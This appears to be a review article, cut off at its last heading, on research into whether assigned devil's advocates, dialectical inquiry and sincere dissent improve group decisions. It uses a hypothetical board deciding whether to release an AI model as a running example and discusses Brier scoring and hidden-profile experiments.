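# Does an Assigned Devil's Advocate Improve Group Judgment About AI Risk?

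## The devil's advocate role and how group judgment is measured

An assigned devil's advocate is a group member instructed to argue against the view the group is coming to favour, whatever that member believes. Companies, committees and intelligence services use the role to test a decision before they commit to it. The role appeals to people who judge the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), such as the chance that an AI system helps a criminal make a weapon or acts against its operators' wishes, because they often read the same papers and get little feedback from events. It might make their judgments more accurate, or it might only leave them more attached to the opinions they started with. Most of the relevant research is indirect and concerns other subjects, such as business cases and hiring decisions.

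The name "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where Pope Sixtus V created the office in the late sixteenth century. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis* (Marchio, 2023), the holder of the office documented every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. The psychologist Irving Janis later recommended the role as one remedy for groupthink, his term for when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining the decision critically.

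After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, President Kennedy asked how such able advisers could have been so stupid. In *Groupthink*, Janis looked for the answer in that decision and others, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. His theory became far more famous than its evidence warrants. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, objects that textbooks and the press present it as established fact. A research summary from the reference publisher EBSCO cites Turner and Pratkanis, who argued in 1998 that no research had supported Janis's original model. Evidence for the devil's advocate therefore has to come from tests of the role itself.

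### Forms of organised disagreement

Suppose a company's review board must decide whether an AI model is safe to release, and every member leans towards yes. The chair asks the board's lawyer to spend the meeting arguing that the model is unsafe, which makes her an assigned devil's advocate. She may privately think the model is safe, and her colleagues may know it.

If she really thinks the model is unsafe and says so, the board has sincere dissent, which the literature also calls authentic or genuine dissent. Her words could be the same in both cases, but a chair can't order sincere dissent and can only produce it by choosing members who already disagree. Similarly, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, who studied 201 employees and managers, created genuine dissent by putting people with different initial preferences in the same three-person group. They created contrived dissent by having groups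 use the devil's advocate technique. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a true dissenter improves other people's thinking more than a role-player does. Several experiments have tested this claim directly.

A devil's advocate can attack a plan without proposing another, but dialectical inquiry requires a full alternative. Mason introduced the procedure to business planning in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), reasoning that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions and suggest better ones. On the review board, one group would write the plan for release and list its assumptions, such as that the model's filters stop most misuse and that monitoring catches the rest within days. Another group would reverse those assumptions and build a complete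 plan on the result, perhaps access for vetted customers only. The board would then hear both plans. Mason tried the method on strategic planning at RMK Abrasives and cited the results as evidence that it reveals assumptions, which is a more modest finding than evidence that the company ended up with a better strategy.

A red team is a group that attacks a plan, assessment or system to find its weaknesses. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes a team that subjects an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions to "rigorous analysis and challenge", and it emphasises independence from the people who made the plan. For the review board, a red team might be outside specialists who spend two weeks trying to make the model give dangerous instructions, or who check the safety assessment for errors. They can find new facts, whereas the lawyer may have only the information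 the board already has. The ministry distinguishes red teams from red cells, whose members take on the viewpoint of an adversary. A red cell here would plan as a criminal with access to the model would.

In adversarial collaboration, two people who sincerely disagree about the model, rather than playing assigned roles, work out together what evidence would settle the matter. They might design a test of the filters and agree, before anyone runs it, which result would support each person's view.

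Practice does not always match these definitions. When American intelligence officials considered a devil's advocate program in 1974, General Daniel Graham suggested that agencies that already disagreed with an estimate could in effect do the advocate's work. For estimates that had passed unanimously year after year, he proposed adding an "artificial" dissent, clearly labelled as such. Marchio discusses both ideas as devil's advocacy, though only the artificial dissent would have come from an assigned advocate. Anyone who reads that "devil's advocates work" therefore has to check which arrangement is meant.

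### What studies measure

Researchers use several quite different measures to judge whether a devil's advocate helped a group. In business experiments, participants typically read a case and write a recommendation, and experts rate its quality. When a task has a right answer, experimenters can count how many groups found it. Many tests of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a judge, also use questions with right answers. Some researchers count the options a group came up with, and others ask members how satisfied they were with the process. If members state probabilities, researchers can compare these with what later happens. They can also ask for opinions before and after the discussion to see how far people moved.

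Entrenchment belongs to this last kind of measure. It means holding a position as firmly as before, or more firmly, after hearing arguments against it. Entrenchment is often a failure, but a board that had the right answer and then heard a poor argument should keep its position. A change of belief shows that the advocate had an effect, but a researcher needs an independent standard of what the board should have believed to know whether that effect was good.

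These measures can give conflicting results within a single experiment. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes a study in which subjects worked on a company's strategy with an expert report, a devil's advocate treatment or dialectical inquiry, each either in writing or on videotape. A control group had no help. Subjects with the written devil's advocate treatment produced more strategic alternatives than those with written dialectical inquiry or a written expert report, but fewer alternatives within functional areas (departments such as marketing or production) than the control group. The devil's advocate treatment reduced the expert report's influence on final recommendations, while dialectical inquiry did not. Both procedures left subjects more satisfied than the expert report did. None of these results shows whether the recommendations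 were any good.

Research on how groups discuss has the same gap. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) list studies in which groups whose members began with different preferences were less overconfident, exchanged more information and showed less bias towards the option they currently favoured. But they point out that studies of the process alone cannot establish that decisions got better, and that even a more creative solution isn't necessarily better.

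### The hidden profile task

Researchers often measure the quality of a group's decisions by giving it a problem with a right answer and dividing the evidence among its members. In this design, called a hidden profile, members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone.

Suppose the review board has only three members: the lawyer, an engineer and the head of security. All three know two facts in favour of release, which are that the model passed the company's standard safety tests and that customers in a three-month trial reported no incidents. Each also knows one reason to wait that the others don't. The lawyer knows that the trial contracts ruled out the riskiest uses. The engineer knows that the standard tests did not cover the model's new ability to run programs unattended. The head of security knows that attackers have got past similar filters on an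 older model. If every fact carries equal weight, each member has two reasons to release and one to wait, so all three favour release. But if they pooled what they know, they would have two reasons to release and three to wait.

In Stasser and Titus's original 1985 experiment, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recount it, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among members in a hidden profile. This is partly because groups tend to negotiate over members' initial preferences instead of examining the evidence in depth. Discussion also favors shared facts, because any member can mention them, while a fact known to only one member comes up only if she mentions it. Members also bring up and repeat information that supports what they already prefer.

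An assigned advocate might help. If the lawyer is told to argue against release, she will certainly mention the trial contracts. The board will hear the other two facts only if her colleagues raise them. Her argument may prompt them to recall problems, or they may spend the hour defending the release.

The standard hidden profile task is limited as evidence about AI risk because the experimenter arranges for the group's first preference to be wrong. Anything that unsettles the consensus therefore has a chance to help, and there is no correct consensus for it to disrupt. Real review boards are presumably right some of the time, and the task cannot measure the harm done when an advocate talks a board out of a sound judgment.

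### Calibration and the Brier score

Judgments about risk are often given as probabilities, and there are better ways to score these than as right or wrong. One is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a board gives many releases a 20% chance of causing a specified harm, and about a fifth of them cause it, the board is well calibrated at that level. But calibration alone is a weak test. If a tenth of all releases lead to harm, a board that says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which releases to stop.

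The Brier score takes account of both. For a single forecast it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and for a set of forecasts one takes the average. Say the review board begins at 5%, hears its devil's advocate, and moves to 20%. The possible scores are these:

| Board's estimate | No harm follows | Harm follows |
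|---|---|---|
| 5%, before the advocate | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 20%, after the advocate | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The move worsens the board's Brier score by 0.0375 if no harm follows and improves it by 0.2625 if harm does. If q is the true chance of harm, the move improves the score on average only when 0.2625 × q is larger than 0.0375 × (1 − q), which means q must be above 0.125, or 12.5%. This threshold is the midpoint between the two estimates because the expected Brier score for an estimate p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), so the estimate closer to q does better on average. The advocate has therefore improved the board's forecast if the true chance is 15%, but made it worse if the true chance is 10%.

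A study that reports only that a devil's advocate made people more concerned doesn't show whether their judgment improved. Intelligence practitioners saw this problem long ago. One of the intelligence officers in Marchio's account wondered what would happen after the advocate put forward an alternative position that the analysts had no grounds to accept: "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it?" Allen Dulles, a former head of the CIA, liked the idea of one or two designated devil's advocates among those estimating Soviet policy. But in a passage that the CIA's *Reflections on Premonitory Intelligence* reproduces, he warned that estimators who always predicted the abnormal would be wrong in most cases.

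However, a decision depends on the severity of a harm as well as its probability. The board could reasonably hold back a model at 5% if the harm were grave enough, and an advocate who made it think properly about the stakes might improve the decision without changing the 5% estimate or, therefore, the Brier score. A former head of CIA analysis made a similar point in 1974, when he said that a formal challenge had most merit where the less likely outcome would have very serious consequences.

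### Why AI risk is hard to score

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability estimate was accurate. If the true chance of harm is 20%, the board that says 20% is exactly right, but four times in five no harm follows and the 5% estimate gets the better score. A researcher would need about 114 independent releases of that kind for the average advantage of the 20% estimate to reach two standard errors, a common rough threshold for ruling out chance.

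The problem is much worse for rarer harms. A board that estimates a 0.1% chance of harm when the true chance is 1% has understated the danger tenfold, which could matter enormously if the harm is a catastrophe. But when no harm follows, its score differs from an accurate board's by about 0.0001. By the same threshold, it would take nearly 2,000 cases to show which board was better, and no one has a record of that many comparable releases of advanced AI models.

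Forecasts about the gravest outcomes that people worry about, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, are also hard to score for other reasons. Some concern dates decades away, long after the board has disbanded. Some concern events that could happen only once, and the worst of these would leave nobody to score the forecasts. A forecast can also affect the outcome. If the lawyer persuades the board to withhold the model, no one finds out whether releasing it would have caused a disaster.

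Researchers use two substitutes for measuring accuracy on catastrophic risk directly. The first is accuracy on questions that will be resolved within months or a few years, such as whether an AI system will reach a given score on a test by a given date. These forecasts can be given Brier scores, but skill at predicting next year's test results may not carry over to judging an unprecedented catastrophe. The second is the quality of a group's reasoning, which experts rate by reading its written assessment and judging whether it considered the important ways things could go wrong. An assessment can be rated highly and still contain an inaccurate estimate. This is a particular problem when studying devil's advocates, because their job is to produce objections. A rater who gives credit for the objections a group considered will tend to favour the group with an advocate, even if its estimate has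 moved further from the truth.

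## Experiments comparing groups with and without a devil's advocate

When researchers give small groups a business case to solve, graders usually rate the plans of groups with a devil's advocate above the plans of groups that talk until they agree. The evidence that an advocate helps is thinner for tasks with a right answer, and thinner still for predictions, which a board judging AI risk has to make. In several experiments the advocate also left members less happy with the decision or with one another.

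### How the experiments work

Tung and Quaddus (2001) report a typical experiment in *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches*. They put 172 first-year students into 37 groups and asked every group to decide how to divide a budget among competing projects and how to rescue a college with many problems. In the nine groups that used devil's advocacy, half the members left the room while the other half wrote down a plan and the assumptions behind it. The absent half then returned, read the plan and assumptions, and criticized them. The plan's writers revised it until the critics accepted it or time ran out. The whole group then voted to rank the recommendations.

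Eight groups used dialectical inquiry, in which the two halves of each group wrote plans based on opposite assumptions and debated them before the vote. The other 20 groups worked by consensus. Their members built one plan together and voted on it, and if the vote wasn't unanimous, they went back to the discussion.

In this design, half the group acts as the advocate, with a written plan to attack and a guaranteed reply. The lawyer on the review board, who argues alone against release for one meeting, has much less support. Other experimenters used a written critique instead of a live advocate. Each participant read an expert's plan with the critique attached, then decided alone. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's paper on dialectical inquiry and concluded that the results depend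 partly on whether people take part in the argument or only read or hear it.

The comparison condition varies too. Some researchers compare the advocate with unchallenged expert advice, others with consensus or free discussion, and a few with no help at all. Better results with an advocate than with unchallenged expert advice show that criticizing an expert is useful. But a review board already discusses its decisions, so it needs to know whether an advocate improves on ordinary discussion.

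### Business cases and their graders

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus in 1986, using groups of MBA students and a business case. Their instructions told the advocate to uncover "all that is wrong with the recommendations, assumptions, facts, and data". Simko (1992) recounts the results in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*. Management teachers and researchers graded each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them, and gave both conflict procedures higher marks than consensus. Dialectical inquiry did better than devil's advocacy at bringing assumptions to the surface.

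Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, got a similar result with middle managers whose careers were advancing fast. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier result as one about students, who know little about running companies and may need a procedure to make them think critically. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry again made better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported more rethinking of their own assumptions. This time the two conflict procedures did equally well. As the managers gained experience with the procedures, including consensus, they made better decisions in less time, so a board that meets often should expect some improvement even without an advocate.

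One explanation is that argument helps a group use what its best members know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its individual members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, and consensus groups did not. According to Simko, the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups also did better than their best member. If that holds for AI risk, it is a strong argument for assigning an advocate, because one person on a mixed board may understand a particular danger far better than the others, and a friendly discussion can dilute her view in a compromise.

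In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) had groups work on a case either face to face or through computers. Groups with devil's advocacy considered more solutions and chose a better recommendation than groups with dialectical inquiry or an expert's advice. Groups that worked through computers considered more solutions than face-to-face groups, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

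Replications with computer support have had less consistent results. Tung and Quaddus summarise three from the 1990s. In one, both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry led groups to more valid assumptions than consensus did. In another, only dialectical inquiry did. In the third, neither did, although both produced better recommendations.

All of these results depend on graders' opinions of what makes a good plan, and those opinions may not suit a safety decision. In a 1980 experiment that Simko describes, Cosier and Aplin mailed a case and a committee report to planners at the charity United Way of America, and judges rated the plans they sent back. The judges consistently gave low ratings to plans from the dialectical inquiry condition and said these plans took too few risks. A board deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model might want that caution.

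In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) objected to relying on judges' ratings and on cases that a group sees only once. They repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game, in which groups run a company over time and the computer records what they do. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and research than groups with a devil's advocate, a consensus procedure or no procedure. The researchers took this as evidence of better long-term planning. Spending is a more objective measure than a judge's rating, but higher spending isn't always a better decision. Each condition also had only four groups of students and two groups of managers.

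### Predictions, profits and the pooled evidence

Some of the earliest experiments had an objective score. In 1978 Cosier and colleagues asked 84 MBA students to predict a quantity from numerical cues, with advice that either conflicted sharply or mostly agreed. Simko reports that the students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but their predictions were no more accurate. The students worked individually and read advice the experimenters had written beforehand, so the result is weak evidence about live argument. Still, it is one of the few results on predictive accuracy, and it gives a reason to doubt a board member's claim that the devil's advocate was useful.

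A companion experiment by the same researchers found better results for the devil's advocate. In it, 108 business undergraduates managed a simulated shop with two products, setting prices, the product mix, advertising and promotions over eight rounds. After two rounds, some students began to receive an expert's plan, some a plan with a critique, and some a plan with a counterplan. The researchers had built three markets that behaved differently, but the students did not know this. In all three markets, students who had the critique earned more than those with the plan alone or the counterplan. In two of the three, they also earned more than students with no planning information.

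The profits are firmer evidence than a grade, but the experiment tested a written critique in a market with stable rules and quick feedback, both of which AI risk lacks. Simko objects that nobody debated the plan and the counterplan, although structured debate is an essential step in dialectical inquiry. Chanin and Shapiro complained that later experiments of this kind supplied a critique in the devil's advocate condition but not in the dialectical inquiry condition. The devil's advocate may therefore have outperformed dialectical inquiry in such experiments because the comparison was unfair.

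Another doubt is that the order in which people saw the material may have affected the results. Several researchers compared the two procedures by having people learn to predict an outcome from cues. For example, people used three financial ratios to predict a company's share price relative to its earnings. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs of an order effect in their own experiment. They concluded that this, along with the contradictory findings of earlier studies, raised serious questions about how researchers had put the two procedures into practice.

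Charles Schwenk tried to settle the dispute by meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies statistically. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989) reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. The conclusions therefore seem to depend on how the studies are combined, which is a reason for caution about the evidence. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's second meta-analysis (1990) found that individuals who had encountered a devil's advocate made better judgments than individuals who had not. This suggests that criticism helps people who are deciding alone, but it is weaker support for assigning a devil's advocate in a meeting, where the others can answer back, take offence or stop listening.

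In Fjermestad's later review, experiments also favour the devil's advocate, while case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry. The field studies involved practising managers with real problems, but Simko notes that the researchers made no statistical comparison with other methods, so the studies can't show that the companies would have done worse without dialectical inquiry. The experiments do compare methods, but they mostly use students. Fjermestad points out that they also leave out leadership, whereas a review board has a chair who can protect the advocate or cut her off.

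The kind of task probably also matters. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 study in which Murrell and colleagues found that high-conflict procedures such as devil's advocacy helped with disjunctive tasks, where the group succeeds if one member finds the answer. The procedures hurt with additive tasks, where everyone's output counts towards the total, and made no difference to conjunctive tasks, where the weakest member holds the group back. Looking for a single fatal flaw in the case for release resembles a disjunctive task, so it would suit an advocate. Working through several hundred test results is closer to an additive task, so arguing would mostly take time from the work.

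More conflict does not always improve a group's decision. De Dreu and Weingart write that disagreement before a discussion seems to help, but that the benefit breaks down quickly as the conflict becomes more intense. Schwenk and Cosier found in 1993 that high-consensus groups generally performed better. Perhaps some of those groups agreed because the answer was clear. A board that agrees has not necessarily failed to think. In Fjermestad's *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), online groups that argued through dialectical inquiry believed they had evaluated the problem more deeply than consensus groups did, but their decisions were no more effective.

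### Hidden profiles

Hidden profile tasks have a correct answer, so researchers can score groups' decisions without graders. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) reported that they knew of no earlier test of devil's advocacy in groups whose members started with different information. They gave groups a murder mystery that members could solve by combining their clues. Groups with an assigned advocate reached better decisions than groups that discussed the mystery freely.

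This experiment compared groups that had an advocate with groups that had an ordinary discussion, on a task with a right answer, so it is closer to the board's situation than most of the business experiments. But the advocate's job was rather broad. According to Roberto's *Devil's Advocates* (2012), the researchers asked one member to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently. They did not observe what the advocates then did. An advocate could have solved the mystery by asking what everyone knew, without opposing anybody. Roberto adds that, in his other research, advocates did better when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ideas.

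Waddell and colleagues also warned that the benefit might shrink in a stronger hidden profile. A partial replication in *Moving the Frame Forward* (Nicholson, 2019) gives some support to that warning. Nicholson put 280 psychology students into 70 groups of four and asked each group to rank three job candidates. Each student's information pointed towards the wrong candidate, and 77% of students initially preferred one of the two weaker candidates. After the groups made a first ranking, the experimenter chose a devil's advocate by seat in some of them. The advocate listed every disadvantage of the ranking and checked it for mistakes and false assumptions. The group discussed these points and then decided whether to change its ranking. Nicholson told all the groups that they could keep their first answer if they thought it was right.

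| Condition | Groups | Groups that moved the best candidate up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated word task | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| Devil's advocate | 25 | 5 (20%) |
| Imagining that the choice had failed | 22 | 7 (32%) |

The difference between the advocate and the word task was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). A rough 95% interval for it runs from 2 percentage points worse to 33 points better, so the result is about as compatible with a large benefit as with none. Nicholson nevertheless treats the result as consistent with that of Waddell and colleagues, because the advocate groups did not differ significantly from the groups that imagined failure, which did beat the word task. This doesn't follow, because with so few groups, the advocate condition can fail to differ significantly from either of the others.

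The comparison also favors the advocate groups, because they spent the interval on the candidates while the word-task groups did something unrelated. Some of the difference could come from the second look alone. The groups in the last row of the table did a version of a premortem, in which people suppose that their decision has turned out badly, list reasons why and look for remedies. They performed at least as well as the advocate groups, and nobody had to play the opponent. A review board could get part of the benefit by scheduling another discussion before its decision becomes final, perhaps one that starts from the assumption that the release went wrong.

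Nicholson's experiment gives a little evidence on whether an advocate might talk a group out of a good judgment. No group with an advocate lowered its ranking of the best candidate. But with only 25 groups, there would be about a 28% chance of that result even if advocates caused such a drop one time in twenty, and any group that had already ranked the best candidate last couldn't have ranked it lower. The advocate also reduced groups' confidence in the weaker candidates without significantly raising their confidence in the best one. That doubt is useful, but it isn't enough to identify the best candidate.

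Even when people hear all the facts, they may not change their minds. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues in which each member of a three-person group argued for a different job candidate and against the other two. The groups shared more of the facts that only one member knew, but their decisions did not improve, probably because people judge evidence by whether it fits what they already prefer. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that this tendency alone would make almost half of groups fail a hidden profile even after members shared all their information. In another experiment the paper cites, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people a written group discussion that contained everything they needed to correct a mistaken first choice, and 97% of them kept that choice.

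That is the harmful kind of entrenchment, and it limits what any advocate can do. Even if the lawyer gets the engineer to tell the board that the standard tests missed the model's new ability to run programs unattended, the head of security may treat this as a minor gap because she came to the meeting in favour of release.

### Friction, satisfaction and acceptance

Several of these experiments found that the devil's advocate had social drawbacks. In the 1986 study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, members of consensus groups were more satisfied than members of conflict groups, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. In the 1989 study, middle managers who used conflict procedures also accepted their groups' decisions less than those who used consensus. Members of the advocate groups in the murder mystery reported more personal friction and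 personality clashes. Waddell and colleagues recommended the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking. Such norms might provide some of the same benefit without an advocate. In a 2001 experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, groups with a norm of independent, critical thought did better on a hidden profile than groups with a norm of consensus.

Nicholson's students also reported more friction with an advocate than after the word task, by about 0.4 standard deviations, although they were not significantly angrier. In the advocate groups, noticing more friction was weakly correlated with anxiety about speaking (0.22), but either could have caused the other. If friction makes people nervous about speaking, an advocate could silence colleagues whose private knowledge the group needs.

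The statistics probably overstate how certain the friction result is. Nicholson compared individual students, but students in the same group of four sat through the same quarrel, so their reports of it aren't independent. If n people sit in groups of m, and answers within a group correlate at r, their answers provide about as much information as those of n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent people. At an illustrative correlation of 0.3, her 280 students would count as about 147. Tung and Quaddus also analysed individuals, so the same caution applies to their results.

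Their results on friction were more encouraging. Students in the advocate groups reported more conflict over the issues than students in consensus groups, averaging 36.9 against 32.9 on the budget problem and 36.7 against 31.4 on the college problem. They reported no more personal conflict, and they thought their conflict had been more productive. The groups used software that let members comment anonymously, which may have kept the criticism from becoming personal. The researchers suggest another possible reason, that students in Singapore are reserved in public. Since every group used the software, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Anonymous written objections would still be easy for a review board to try.

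Contrary to the 1986 result, Chanin and Simko found that players of their business game were more satisfied with devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry than with consensus. Both students and managers found the debates of dialectical inquiry exhilarating. So whether these methods make group members less satisfied seems to depend on the setting. People may well enjoy arguing about a game, but they probably don't enjoy arguing about whether a colleague's safety tests were any good, especially if his promotion depends on the answer. No student in these experiments had a promotion at stake.

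Some effects that these researchers count as drawbacks may not be drawbacks for a board that estimates risk. A company needs its managers to accept a strategy because they have to carry it out. But a board member who feels less sure of a decision after hearing the objections may have a more accurate idea of how uncertain it is. Damage to working relationships is a more serious problem, since the same people will have to judge the next model together.

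Simko tested a way to make the argument less personal. In his version of dialectical inquiry, each half of the group writes a plan and then argues for the other half's plan. These groups performed about as well as groups using the ordinary procedure and reported significantly less conflict. Practice may also help, because the middle managers reacted better to their procedures as they gained experience with them. Most of the other groups met only once, so their complaints may partly reflect the awkwardness of arguing on instruction for the first time.

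## Experiments comparing assigned and sincere dissenters

A few experiments compare dissenters who believe what they argue with advocates assigned to disagree, and in most of them sincere dissent does more good. Some psychologists also argue that an assigned advocate backfires by leaving listeners more attached to their first opinion, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### The same arguments from different speakers

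People usually argue better for what they believe, so a simple comparison of assigned and sincere dissenters could not separate the effect of conviction from the effect of better arguments. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which devil's advocates struggled to argue points they did not believe and produced superficial objections. In two experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues removed the difference in argument quality by giving both kinds of dissenter the same script.

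Nemeth describes both experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands ranging from $1–$75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier testing that people would choose a low award, and every participant's choice was below $150,000.

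Participants then read messages that seemed to come from the others at the table but that the researchers had written in advance. Each participant learned that two of the others agreed with her, and that the third either agreed as well or held out for a high award. The holdout made identical arguments in groups where she appeared to be giving her own opinion and in groups where the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

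Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of the reading, and noted whether the thoughts favoured the participant's own position or considered both sides. People who had faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most ideas of their own, and they gave balanced attention to both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their own position. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, call this cognitive bolstering, meaning that listeners strengthen their first view instead of reconsidering it. On the review board, the engineer might respond to the lawyer's assigned case against release by thinking of reasons why the customer trial was good enough.

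In the first experiment, participants did not know what the advocate really thought. The second tested whether telling them would help. Participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice of the researchers, who typed her comments from a script. She was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate:

- an advocate whose own view nobody knew
- an advocate who, as everyone knew, really agreed with the majority
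- an advocate who, as everyone knew, believed what she was arguing

The last of these differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the role. Participants then wrote as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality. Those who faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions and scored higher on a measure that combined quantity with quality. Results did not differ significantly among the three kinds of advocate, even though almost everyone had expected the advocate's real view to matter.

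Nemeth suggests that people treat an assigned dissenter differently from a sincere one, even when the assigned dissenter agrees with what she is arguing. The group can't persuade her to drop a position she was assigned, so they have less reason to engage with her. A sincere dissenter also shows courage and conviction, which in Nemeth's view makes listeners consider that they might be wrong.

Her account gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences, so it is hard to judge how reliable the results are. The finding that the three advocates had similar effects is particularly uncertain, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. An experiment needs about 64 people per condition, or 256 for four conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions.

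The script also prevented the advocate from choosing her best argument or answering a reply, which is much of what makes an advocate useful. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise a related doubt about such experiments, that encountering a different opinion individually may not have the same effect as discussing one in a group.

### Disagreement in live groups

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested assigned and sincere dissent among 201 employees and managers in live three-person groups. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers looked for biased information search, in which a group mostly seeks information that supports the option it already favours. A review board would show this bias if it asked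 for more results from tests the model had passed but never asked how attackers got past the filters on the older model.

Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent this bias. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who have just learned that a colleague disagrees are less sure of themselves and look harder for contrary evidence. This result is among the more relevant ones for a company board because the participants were working adults and the researchers measured what they did next. However, the 201 participants made up only 67 groups, or about 17 per condition if the researchers divided them evenly among the four conditions. With that many groups, a comparison between only real disagreement and only an advocate would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about one standard deviation.

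A fairer search for information doesn't guarantee a better decision. The 2006 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested decisions directly by having 135 three-person groups of students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. On the full facts, the best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each rival had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student in a hidden profile group saw only three strengths and three weaknesses for the best candidate, and four strengths and two weaknesses for each rival. The researchers asked students which candidate they preferred and used their answers to form the groups, so anyone who disagreed did so sincerely.

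| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two favoured one wrong candidate, one favoured another | 28% |
| All three favoured different wrong candidates | 25% |
| Two favoured the same wrong candidate, one favoured the best | 65% |
| Two favoured different wrong candidates, one favoured the best | 59% |
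| No hidden profile: every member had all the facts | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when no member favoured the best candidate at the start. Of the 46 groups that disagreed in this way, 12 chose the best candidate, compared with 2 of the 28 unanimous groups. The researchers report this difference as just significant (p = 0.044), although an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.065. There is stronger evidence that having one member who already favoured the best candidate helped, since 26 of those 42 groups chose correctly. That member had no more information than the others and could not have proved her case alone.

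The recordings suggest that disagreement helped by forcing groups to keep talking, which brought out more facts. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while unanimous groups averaged 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One unanimous group mentioned no facts. Its members told each other whom they preferred, found that they agreed, and stopped. Groups that disagreed also said more about the candidate whom nobody had wanted. This fits the claim in Nemeth's overview, *Minority Influence Theory*, that dissenters stimulate thought "even when they are wrong".

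Earlier evidence was less favourable. In Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment, groups that were supposed to contain two opposing factions solved the hidden profile 12% of the time, against 24% for groups that were supposed to agree. But the researchers had tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, and a later analysis found that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences. The 2006 study avoided this problem by using people's stated preferences to form groups. This made assignment less random, because the experimenters formed unanimous groups, which were the hardest to get, whenever they could.

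*Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 28 three-person groups made four decisions each. In half of the groups, each member argued for an assigned option, and members swapped options every three minutes until everyone had argued for all three. The study had no assigned devil's advocates, so these groups are the nearest comparison. With practice, they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew (37% on the first decision, 49% on the fourth). The other groups showed no such increase.

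The extra facts did not significantly improve decisions, and groups solved only 7% of the hidden profiles across both conditions. No group found a right answer that none of its members had preferred at the start, whereas 12 of the 46 groups with real disagreement did so in the other study. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, and in 76% of the hidden profile discussions all three members began with the same wrong preference. Greitemeyer and colleagues estimated that, with 14 groups in each condition, they had only a 51% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on decisions.

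For the fourth decision, the researchers used a problem in which everyone's facts already pointed to the right answer. They were testing whether advocacy would talk groups out of a good choice, which an ordinary hidden profile cannot show. Of the 28 groups, 25 chose correctly, so at least 11 of the 14 advocacy groups did. This is mildly reassuring for a board that worries about being argued out of a sound judgment.

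### What an objection tells a listener

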